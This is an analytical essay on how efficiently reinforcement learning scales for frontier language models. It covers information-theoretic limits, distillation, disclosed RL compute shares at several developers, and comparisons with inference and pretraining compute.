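*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in September 2025, contains the best-known version of the argument. Ord estimates that a pretraining token provides at most 16 bits of information, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Much of the next token soon becomes predictable, so he puts the figure at about 3 bits for most of training. For RL, he assumes at least 10,000 tokens per attempt for early reasoning models and about a million for long agentic tasks. He concludes that the shift to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In *How Well Does RL Scale*, he connects this to a separate estimate of RL's returns, based on OpenAI's charts.

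The figure of 3 bits per token is probably too high. Ord checks it against GPT-4, which by his rough numbers had 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage for its 10¹² parameters and was trained on 10¹³ tokens, giving 3 bits per token. But this counts every binary digit used to store a parameter. Schulman and colleagues cite research that found networks can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would lower the result to 0.2 bits per token. They put the typical pretraining loss at about 1 bit per token. With either figure, RL on 10,000-token attempts would still get far less information per token than pretraining, by a factor of 2,000 to 10,000.

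Ord's figures assume a success rate near 50%, where a pass or fail gives the most information. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, points out that a model starting from scratch spends most of its training far below that rate. If each tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of compute, a model going from one success in 100,000 to one in ten spends nearly all its compute at rates where it learns almost nothing from each attempt. At one in 100,000, being shown the answer gives about 92,000 times as much information as a pass or fail. In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that this is why developers need so many worked examples from human experts, since RL can reinforce a correct solution only if the model already has some chance of producing it.

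This explains why RL comes after pretraining. It is a weaker argument against using RL on a strong base model, because developers can choose tasks the model already solves fairly often.

### Longer tasks

A pass or fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt, so the number of tokens needed per bit grows in proportion to the attempt's length. At a success rate of 50%, learning one bit requires 10,000 tokens if each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, and a million if each attempt is a million tokens long. Ord quotes an example from the writer Steve Newman, in which models trained on month-long projects would get one bit of learning per month.

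Success rates can also fall as tasks get longer. Suppose each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time, and one failure ruins the attempt. The model then completes 37% of 100-step tasks but only 0.7% of 500-step tasks. The average number of attempts per success grows exponentially with the number of steps, from about 3 at 100 steps to about 150 at 500, and each attempt is also five times as long. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, since real agents can notice and repair mistakes, and training makes individual steps more reliable. But they show why developers prefer to lengthen tasks gradually rather than start with very long ones.

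A low information rate doesn't by itself make compute grow exponentially with performance. If RL always extracted a ten-thousandth as much information per token as pretraining, every gain might take 10,000 times the compute, but the low rate wouldn't increase the factor by which compute grows from one gain to the next. Hilton and colleagues describe a similar effect for longer horizons.

The information argument implies worsening returns only if the number of tokens per bit of information keeps rising as the model improves. In pretraining, it rises by a factor of about 5 on Ord's figures, as the information per token falls from 16 bits to 3. In RL, it rises by a factor of 100 when attempts lengthen from 10,000 tokens to a million. So the argument is much stronger for a developer who keeps moving to longer tasks than for one who trains on problems of a fixed length.

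### A few bits can change a lot

The amount of information in feedback is also a poor measure of how much a model improves. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N finished training runs conveys at most log₂ N bits about the scorer, so picking the best of eight conveys at most three bits. But this bound doesn't limit how much better the chosen run is, since, as the paper notes, one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

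Schulman and colleagues tested a prediction of the bits argument using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. If RL supplies little information, a very small adapter should be able to hold everything the model learns. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter, with 3 million parameters, reached the same peak performance as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, small adapters fell behind once the dataset was too large for them.

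These results support the claim that RL adds little information, but they also show that a little information can change a model substantially. By the same count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 670 kilobytes, and that was enough to produce a reasoning model.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that calls itself speculative, suggests that RL can work despite its inefficiency because every bit of the reward concerns success at the task. In pretraining, most bits concern the exact wording of text that nobody needs the model to reproduce, and these bits act as noise for any one task. On this account, RL makes fast progress when the base model needs only a small change, but could not teach a model language from scratch.

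The essay's main evidence that denser information can be worse is less convincing. The evidence is that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts, where every token contributes to the loss, works less well than RL. But by Schulman's argument, those tokens contain no new information because the model wrote them, so the only new information is which attempts succeeded. Both methods get at most one bit per attempt, and fine-tuning on successes discards the failures.

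Ord anticipates much of this. He says his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit of information about success may be worth more than a bit about a hastily written online comment. He guesses that RL gives depth on the tasks developers train on, but much less of the unplanned breadth that came with pretraining. That would be a serious drawback for a general-purpose model, but it wouldn't show up on a benchmark for the trained skill.

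### Paying for step-by-step rewards

One remedy is to score the steps of an attempt separately. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), Singh, Chen and colleagues used 1,668 runs on six small models to test whether the benefit justifies the extra tokens. Their main method cuts each solution at five points and has the model write four continuations from each point. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point, and each step gets credit for how much it changed that chance.

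The 20 continuations average about half the length of a full solution, so they should use about ten elevenths of the tokens, and the measured share was 91%. With the same number of tokens, plain GRPO made 584 updates and the step-by-step method made 50. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the differences from plain GRPO were:

| Basis of comparison | Four continuations per cut | One continuation per cut |
|---|---|---|
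| Equal updates | +1.5 points | – |
| Equal tokens | −14.3 points | −6.8 points |
| Equal training time | −7.8 points | −2.2 points |

The loss is smaller at equal training time because chips can generate many continuations at once and the model doesn't have to train on them, but even then, none of the four step-by-step variants beat plain GRPO.

With four continuations per cut, the model gets 21 pass-or-fail results for the tokens of about 11 full solutions. That is nearly twice as many results per token as plain GRPO, yet the model learned much less from the same number of tokens. But the solutions in this experiment had at most 380 tokens, so a single result at the end was already fairly informative. A deficit of 6.6 points remained with a limit of 768 tokens, but we can't infer much from either length about attempts of a million tokens, where scoring the steps should matter most.

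A scorer can supply more information from each attempt by returning more than a pass or fail. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the model richer feedback on its attempt, then has the model use that feedback to judge each token it wrote. This beat GRPO even when the researchers averaged the judgments into one number per attempt, so part of the advantage came from the better feedback. Scoring tokens separately added a further gain. *SIPO* (2026) combines similar token scores with the ordinary reward, so the model still trains directly on task success.

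### Learning from a teacher

On-policy distillation gets a dense training signal from a second model. The student generates its own attempts, as in RL, and a teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. The token's advantage is log π_teacher − log π_student, which is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. An attempt of N tokens therefore gives N scores instead of one, and the teacher only has to score the attempt, which is much faster than generating it.

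In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Kevin Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps. Because the student could also learn from shorter attempts and smaller batches, they estimate that distillation needed 50 to 100 times less compute than RL. They also cite the Qwen team's figures for a student learning from a different teacher, where distillation reached 74.4% on the AIME 2024 competition in 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL reached 67.6% in 17,920.

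Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO*, compared on-policy distillation with GRPO at equal FLOP and found that the choice of teacher determined which did better. With a separately trained teacher, distillation generally did worse. On coding, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 46.4% with GRPO, but peaked at 36.7% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher after about 76 times as much compute. The teacher's reading of the student's attempts added only about 40% to the compute per token, so it can't explain the result. The students also tended to write longer and longer responses.

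They then tried the problems where a dense signal should help most, which the student had failed in all 32 trial attempts and the teacher usually solved. GRPO still finished ahead on held-out problems of the same kind. The student may have been able to solve some of these problems occasionally, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 19% chance of failing 32 times in a row. On outside tests, distillation peaked higher than GRPO in three of eight groups of problems, and the teacher did badly in all three.

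A GRPO-trained copy of the student was a far better teacher. On mathematics, distillation from that copy matched its accuracy with 50 times fewer FLOP than the RL had used, close to Lu and colleagues' figure. With eight attempts per problem instead of one, distillation used 6 times fewer. But distillation copies a strategy that RL has already found, so someone has to run the RL first. For a single subject, the resulting teacher is already the model the developer wants.

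Copying is useful when a developer wants several skills in one model. Liu and colleagues trained separate specialist models in mathematics and coding, then distilled both into one student model. Distillation added 5.2% to the compute used to train the specialists, and the whole process matched GRPO on the combined subjects with 42% fewer FLOP. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two recent open models, use the same general approach.

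Even the largest of these savings is far smaller than the difference in information. With attempts of several thousand tokens, the teacher supplies thousands of times as many scores, but the student needs only 7 to 10 times fewer steps. With a poorly matched teacher, the extra information saves no compute. Ord's factor of up to a million therefore can't be read as a difference in compute.

### Keeping tasks at medium difficulty

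A developer can also get more from each attempt by choosing tasks that the model solves about half the time. Singh and colleagues tested this by drawing 24 problems at each step, predicting the model's success rate on each without extra attempts, and training on the six closest to 50% plus two chosen at random. With the same number of tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by 0.8 points for one with 1.5 billion. With the same training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Plain GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the method.

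Gains this small are less surprising because H(p) is flat in the middle. An attempt carries at least half a bit at any success rate from 11% to 89%, so selection adds little if most problems are in that range. Selection helps more when many problems are nearly impossible or nearly mastered, and the prompt filters in Khatri and colleagues' recipe already remove the mastered ones.

Selection can't help when the goal is reliability on a particular task. Ord points out that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, where results again carry little information. At 99%, an attempt gives the same 0.08 bits as at 1%, and a developer needs about 100 attempts to see one failure. Switching to harder problems would increase the information per attempt, but it would train the model on a different task.

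## How much compute developers spend on RL

A developer can easily multiply its RL compute by ten when RL makes up 1% of a model's training cost, but not when it makes up half. The number of tenfold increases left therefore depends on how much developers already spend on RL, and many publish little about it. Some companies have disclosed chip hours or costs, and others have shown a chart without units. Outsiders have estimated RL compute for a few more models from details of their training.

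### DeepSeek-R1 and other early reasoning models

The best early figure is for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues, citing DeepSeek's own paper, say its RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, DeepSeek-V3. The GPUs were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with similar arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute behind AI models, gave a much higher estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in May 2025. It estimated that the RL used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 20% of the pretraining compute, and 2 trillion tokens. R1 had RL stages of its own, so its percentage could differ from R1-Zero's, but probably not by a factor of five.

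Two checks suggest that the estimate is too high. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second and that training achieves 30% of that speed. On those assumptions, 100,000 GPU-hours provide about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3.6% of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI gives for pretraining V3. The token count also seems too high. R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts during training, so 2 trillion tokens would mean about 380,000 per attempt, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, averaged 42,000 on competitive programming problems. Unless R1's own RL stages were several times larger than R1-Zero's, 10²³ FLOP, or about 4% of pretraining compute, is a better starting point.

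Some other early models used much less RL compute relative to pretraining. Nvidia disclosed 140,000 GPU-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, more than DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Epoch AI estimates that this was still less than 1% of the pretraining compute, because Meta had used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the original base model. Microsoft's RL stage for Phi-4-reasoning had only 90 steps, each with eight attempts at 64 problems. Assuming 10,000 tokens per attempt, Epoch AI calculates that this stage used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.01% of the pretraining compute.

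Nvidia and Microsoft had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other models, including DeepSeek-R1 in Nvidia's case and OpenAI's o3-mini in Microsoft's. They therefore also benefited from RL that DeepSeek and OpenAI had already run.

### Tenfold steps at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. During the o3 livestream, it showed a chart of AIME scores against training compute, with o3 at ten times the compute of o1. The presenters didn't say what kind of training compute the chart measured. Epoch AI infers that it was RL compute, since the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If the chart had measured total training compute, a model with so little would probably have failed at competition mathematics. The inference is convincing, but it gives only a ratio, because OpenAI did not publish an absolute amount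 for either model, as The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* points out.

xAI went further in July 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company announced that it had run RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 chips, using over ten times as much compute as before. It had also made training six times as efficient. A chart from the launch showed Grok 4's RL compute level with its pretraining compute. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that the tenfold increase was relative to Grok 3. If the two models had the same amount of pretraining, RL therefore rose from about 10% of pretraining to about 100%.

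These are xAI's claims about its own product, and they include no absolute figures. At launch, xAI had not published a model card or described how it built the model, according to the newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. "Pretraining scale" could also refer to the number of chips rather than total compute.

The Decoder puts Grok 3's training at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If we take xAI's chart literally, Grok 4's RL would also have taken around 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times as much as R1-Zero's, but this is a rough inference because the chart has no units. According to R&D World, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more RL compute than any rival model, but outsiders couldn't check this without absolute figures from xAI and its rivals.

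### Why early growth was cheap

Let P be the compute used for pretraining and r the compute used for RL as a fraction of P. Total compute is then P × (1 + r), and multiplying RL compute by ten multiplies the total by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r). The table below holds pretraining compute fixed. Its last column shows the largest increase in RL compute a developer could make if its total compute budget grew fourfold.

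| RL as a share of pretraining | Total cost (pretraining = 1) | Increase from the row above | RL growth possible with four times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – | 304 times |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 34 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times | 7 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times | 4.3 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times | 4.0 times |

A developer that raises RL compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute gets ten times the RL for 9% more money. Going from 100% to 1,000% multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Once RL makes up nearly all of the cost, ten times the RL costs almost ten times as much.

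The four steps in the table add RL compute equal to 0.09, 0.9, 9 and 90 times the compute used for pretraining. Under a log-linear law, the compute needed for each point of improvement rises tenfold from one step to the next, from the start. Developers could ignore this at first because pretraining used so much more compute than RL. Someone who compared the gain from o1 to o3 with the total compute used to train either model could easily underestimate how much the next equal gain would require.

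At the launch of Grok 4, Elon Musk said it had "100 times more training than Grok 2", the result of two successive tenfold increases, according to R&D World. But if RL compute rose from 10% to 100% of the same amount of pretraining compute, the total rose only from 1.1 to 2 times pretraining compute between Grok 3 and Grok 4, a factor of 1.8. The second tenfold increase can then apply only to RL. If the first applied to all training, Grok 4 had about 18 times as much training as Grok 2.

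The 1 + r calculation is less useful when a developer runs RL again on a model it has already pretrained, because the pretraining money is already spent and ten times as much RL requires ten times as much new spending. The calculation also leaves out experiments. Khatri and colleagues' whole study took more than four times as many GPU-hours as its longest run. Epoch AI warns that if developers need many parallel experiments to find out which problems and rewards work, their total costs could be far greater than the cost of the main run.

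### DeepSeek's later models

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek reported that its RL budget had passed 10% of the cost of pretraining, and that performance had improved consistently as this budget grew over several months. DeepSeek argued that open models lagged on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little compute after pretraining.

DeepSeek's 10% figure is a lower limit, and it's unclear what it covers. DeepSeek describes it as the RL budget in one place and the post-training budget in another. The company used RL to train separate specialist models in six areas, including mathematics and programming, then trained the final model on their outputs before further RL. It doesn't specify whether the 10% includes the compute used to train the specialists.

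V3.2's share was still at least 2.7 times R1-Zero's 3.75%. V3.2 came from the same line of pretrained models as R1-Zero, so most of the increase probably came from more RL rather than less pretraining.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) doesn't report how much compute DeepSeek used for RL. Pretraining compute is easier to estimate. The larger V4 model uses 49 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 33 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times as much as for V3.

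For V4, DeepSeek replaced the final stage of mixed RL with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers, each of which had gone through RL separately. To calculate r, an outsider would have to add up the specialists' RL runs and decide whether distillation counts as RL compute. V4 also uses compute to grade its own attempts on tasks that a simple program can't check. Two developers could therefore report very different values of r for the same work.

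### Xiaomi's figures for MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that it spent $2.6 million on RL for the Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash model. We can estimate r by calculating what the pretraining would have cost at about $2 million per 10²⁴ FLOP, a price based on Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-V3.

| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active for each token | 42 billion | 15 billion |
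| Pretraining tokens | 30 trillion | 48 trillion |
| Pretraining compute, estimated | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Pretraining cost, estimated | $15 million | $9 million |
| RL spending, disclosed | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| RL as a share of pretraining, estimated | 17% | 10% |

Xiaomi may have paid a different price for its chips. It also trained both models on agent-focused data between pretraining and RL, and counting that stage as pretraining would lower both shares.

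The Pro model's share is also lower in FLOP than in cost. Updating the model took 43.5% of the cost of RL, generating attempts took 43.8%, and grading took 12.7%. If a dollar spent on updates bought as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on pretraining, the updates used about 7.5% of the pretraining FLOP. Generating the same tokens takes a third as much arithmetic as updating on them, which adds another 2.5%. The total is about 10% before grading, compared with 17% by cost, so the r a developer reports depends on which measure it uses.

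The nearly even split between generation and updates is also unusual, since generation took most of the chip time in many smaller runs. Xiaomi used very large batches, which keep the generating chips busier. Each step had 16 attempts at each of 1,568 problems, or about 25,000 in total, averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each. One step takes roughly 10²¹ FLOP by the rule of 2 FLOP for generation and 6 for training, so about a hundred steps would use as much compute as R1-Zero's entire RL run.

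Over the course of RL, the Pro model's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6, and the Flash model's rose from 48.7 to 65.7. By the estimates above, Xiaomi got these gains with RL compute equal to 17% and 10% of pretraining compute, respectively. Developers starting from a small RL budget could therefore still get large improvements in late 2026 with little additional compute. But another tenfold increase would take the Pro model's RL compute from 17% to 170% of pretraining compute and multiply its total training compute by about 2.3.

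Some runs were larger in absolute terms. Reflection's four-week run on about 10,500 chips used about 7 million GPU-hours if every chip ran throughout. That is 70 times as many as R1-Zero used, though the two companies' chips may differ in speed. The GPU-hours alone aren't enough to calculate the run's compute as a share of pretraining compute.

### Meta's curves for Muse Spark

Meta published RL scaling curves for its Muse Spark model but did not disclose how much compute it used. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows pass@1 and pass@16 on the training tasks rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps. It also shows accuracy rising smoothly on tasks the model hadn't seen in training, which is better evidence of useful progress.

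Meta interprets the rise in pass@16 as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without narrowing the range of its reasoning. The rise would be stronger evidence for this if it had been measured on new problems.

The curves can't be converted directly into a law for compute, because some steps use more compute than others. Meta penalised long reasoning during training. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. If later steps use more tokens than earlier ones, ten times as many steps take more than ten times the compute. Outsiders would need the number of tokens per step to correct for this, and also the number of parameters to calculate FLOP. Meta did not disclose the number of parameters, according to the newsletter article *Life After Llama*.

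Meta also reports that its new pretraining methods let it reach the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick, an earlier model, with less than a tenth of the compute. Improvements like this can raise r even when RL compute doesn't grow, so a high r may reflect efficient pretraining as well as heavy use of RL. If a developer cuts pretraining compute by a factor of ten and uses the same amount for RL, r rises tenfold.

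### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened

In its May 2025 article, Epoch AI also projected that RL compute would grow tenfold every three to five months if developers kept up the pace from o1 to o3. The total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Because RL is part of that total, its growth would have to slow to roughly the same rate once it caught up. Epoch AI expected this to happen by 2026 if the largest RL runs at the time were near R1's scale, and added that progress in reasoning models might then slow too.

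The forecast doesn't depend much on the exact estimate for R1. If RL used 6 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2025 and frontier models used 10²⁶ FLOP in total, RL would catch up in 8 to 15 months. With the lower estimate of 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, it would take 10 to 20 months, so RL would catch up between late 2025 and September 2026.

The figures available since then can be compared with this:

| Model | Date | RL as a share of pretraining | Basis |
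|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | Disclosed, as cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | Inferred from xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | more than 10% | Disclosed |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | – | Curves in steps only |
| DeepSeek-V4 | June 2026 | – | No RL figure in DeepSeek's account of the training |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | October 2026 | about 10% | Estimated from disclosed spending |
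| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | October 2026 | about 17% | Estimated from disclosed spending |

If xAI's chart is accurate, RL compute caught up with pretraining compute at one leading company only two months after the forecast. That supports Epoch AI's view that, at its early pace, RL would soon be too large to scale up without adding much to total training spending. But this is a single case, and it depends on the least detailed of the disclosures.

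DeepSeek's RL compute grew much more slowly than tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, it would have multiplied by 160 to 4,600 in the eleven months from R1 to V3.2. Its reported share rose from 3.75% to above 10%. Xiaomi's estimated shares were still between 10% and 17% in October 2026. Epoch AI was forecasting the largest runs, and these companies may have had less compute to spend, so their figures don't refute the forecast. They do show that RL didn't catch up with pretraining at every developer. DeepSeek also reported that V3.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 on reasoning tests, so a developer could apparently build a competitive model with less compute for RL than for pretraining.

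It is harder to check whether RL compute grew more slowly after it caught up with pretraining compute. xAI promised in its Grok 4 announcement to keep increasing RL to "unprecedented levels", but a single figure from when the two were equal can't show how fast RL grew afterwards. Several months later, demand for RL training material was still rising. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, says that more than half of its training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. But this covers only one supplier, and a developer can buy many more RL tasks without increasing its compute at the same rate.

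Budget limits are a stronger reason to expect slower growth at any company that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining. If its total training compute keeps growing fourfold a year and all of the increase goes to RL, RL compute can grow by a factor of 7 in the first year and 4.4 in the second. A tenfold increase would therefore take more than a year, compared with the four months between o1 and o3.

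## Whether RL compute buys less than inference or pretraining compute

A developer with more compute can run more RL, pretrain a better base model, or let the finished model reason for longer each time someone uses it (inference scaling). If RL improves performance least for each tenfold increase in compute, developers have less reason to keep expanding it now that it can be a large part of training costs.

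Toby Ord argued in October 2025 that RL does give the smallest return. His essay, *How Well Does RL Scale*, has four premises:

1. RL raises scores about half as fast as inference. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much RL compute raised the score on the AIME mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. At RL's rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the compute.
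2. The trend continued after o1. OpenAI's chart for o3, based on another version of AIME, rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows by a factor of 10,000.
3. Inference in turn buys less than pretraining. Ord takes it that matching 100 times the pretraining compute requires about 1,000 times the inference compute. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would need about 1,000,000 times the compute.
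4. RL no longer starts from a low base. Ord estimates that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. They can't do that again, because RL now makes up too much of the total.

Each GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as its predecessor. Ord concludes that RL alone can't deliver another improvement as large as the one between successive models. He calculates that to get one for Grok 4, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as its current one.

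Ord still expected some progress from relatively little extra compute. In his October essay, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning from a tenfold increase in RL compute. In the revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, written that November, he allowed for one or two jumps from increases of 10 or 100 times.

### How steep the slopes are

The o1 charts come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). In both charts, the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and Ord presumes that each line is the middle of an S-curve. If that curve is a sigmoid running from 0% to 100%, we can calculate its exponent B from the line's slope, since going from 20% to 80% takes 16^(1/B) times the compute.

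| Chart | Change in score | Increase in compute | Average gain from 10 times the compute | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 points | 0.30 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 points | 0.33 |
| o1, inference | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 points | 0.60 |

The 10,000-fold figure is approximate. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute on a straight line with the slope of o1's RL chart, about 7,400 times on one with the slope of the o3 chart, and about 11,000 times on a sigmoid with o1's exponent. Small errors in reading the chart matter more than the choice of curve. If both ends of o1's RL line were off by 3 points in opposite directions, the straight-line estimate could be as low as 1,200 times or as high as 28,000.

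Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* makes a similar objection. It calls Ord's observation interesting but says it is hard to draw strong conclusions from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, especially since scaling trends often depend on details. Ord's revision partly answers this by reproducing a version of the o1 charts with relative compute labels, which confirm that both compute axes cover a factor of 100. The labels don't give absolute compute or show how long the model reasoned at each point on the RL chart.

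### Why one RL run can look much steeper

OpenAI's RL charts give a B of about 0.3, far below the value of nearly 2 for Khatri and colleagues' main recipe.

The two values aren't directly comparable, however, because the first assumes a ceiling of 100%, while the second measures progress towards a fitted ceiling of 61%. If Khatri and colleagues' standard run started at 30%, the tenfold increase in compute centred on the curve's midpoint would add about 25 points, and the next tenfold increase would add only 3. On OpenAI's RL chart, each tenfold increase adds about 16. Over both increases, the steeper curve would gain 28 points, less than the 33 gained on OpenAI's shallower curve.

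The experiments also differ. Khatri and colleagues tracked a single recipe on problems held out from the training set, whereas OpenAI tested on a separate competition and did not say whether the points on its chart came from a single run. OpenAI could also have changed the recipe between o1 and o3 in ways that raised the ceiling.

If a developer moves to a new recipe whenever the old one levels off, a series of steep curves can look like one long, shallow line. Khatri and colleagues' move to longer responses, which raised the curve's ceiling but delayed its midpoint, is one such change. An exponent near 2 can therefore describe a single run while an exponent near 0.3 describes a company's progress over several. The shallow line is more relevant for estimating how much compute the next large improvement will need, but it reflects better methods as well as more compute.

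### What else changed between o1 and o3

The second premise treats o3 as o1 with ten times the RL compute. OpenAI's (2025) launch announcement for o3 described an extra order of magnitude in both training compute and reasoning at inference. OpenAI also trained o3 to use tools. If the o3 points on the chart came from longer reasoning, inference accounts for some of the gain, and RL's slope is even shallower than Ord estimated. The slope would also be shallower if some of the gain came from better training data or a better base model.

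Ord's second comparison reduces this problem. It uses OpenAI's charts of scores against tokens used, on which o3 needs about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. By this measure, ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as three times the inference compute, which matches the slopes. OpenAI also reports that o3 beats o1 at equal cost and response time. But the comparison can't separate the effect of RL compute from that of better data or methods.

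GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of software engineering and science. Ord points out that this would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute. But he infers that increase from the pattern he is trying to confirm, so GPT-5 adds little independent support.

Nearly all the training curves in the argument come from one mathematics competition, and RL's effects vary a lot between tests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), an OpenAI paper, reports programming results for some of the same models. From o1-preview to o1, which was trained further, scores rose by 30 points on AIME, 8.6 on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and 3 on HackerRank Astra (programming projects). From o1 to o3, the SWE-bench Verified score rose by another 22.8 points, more than twice the earlier increase.

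o1 had a rating of 1,673 on Codeforces, a programming competition site, and an early version of o3 had 2,724. If a tenfold increase in RL compute had caused the whole difference, the exponent would be about 2.6 by the Elo conversion given earlier, almost nine times the value for mathematics. Compute alone probably didn't cause all of it, but the gap between the two exponents shows how poorly the slope on one test predicts the slope on another.

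The amount of inference compute that RL can replace also varies. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI gave o1 extra RL on programming and built a system to generate 10,000 solutions and choose 50 to submit. The system scored 213 points. A later version of o3, with about 1,000 solutions per problem and a much simpler way of choosing 50, scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The earlier system reached that threshold only when it could submit 10,000 solutions. The better model made up for far more than a threefold difference in attempts, although each of o3's attempts may have been longer and OpenAI also trained it on newer data.

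### The exchange rate with pretraining

The 1,000,000 figure is the product of two exchange rates, so errors in them compound. Ord bases the rate between pretraining and inference on Jones's experiments with Hex and a report from Epoch AI.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones measured how well agents played on a nine-by-nine board when they used different amounts of inference compute to search before each move. Ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much inference compute. At that rate, 100 times as much training compute could replace about 225 times as much inference compute.

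A larger problem with using this result is that the Hex agents learned entirely through RL, starting from random parameters, so Jones measured how RL compute trades off against inference compute with no pretraining involved. Ten times the RL compute helped as much as 15 times the inference compute in Hex, but only as much as about 3 times in OpenAI's models. The Hex result shows that RL compute doesn't always help less than inference compute, but Hex agents are very different from language models, and the result doesn't show that OpenAI's charts are wrong.

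In the Epoch AI report *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, including pruning models and having them write out their reasoning. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more compute at inference.

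MIRI compared this with results on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To reach 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of about 111,000. MIRI describes this as a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts give a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which is close to Jones's figure.

Ord had used a wider range earlier that year. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published by Forethought, he wrote that using ten times as much inference compute often improves performance as much as increasing pretraining compute by 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude. The table squares each inference factor to get the RL factor, as Ord's argument does.

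| Basis for the exchange rate | Inference compute worth 100 times the pretraining | RL compute worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 225 times | about 50,000 times |
| GPQA Diamond | about 210 times | about 43,000 times |
| Ord's earlier range | 100 to 10,000 times | 10,000 to 100 million times |
| Ord's argument | 1,000 times | 1 million times |

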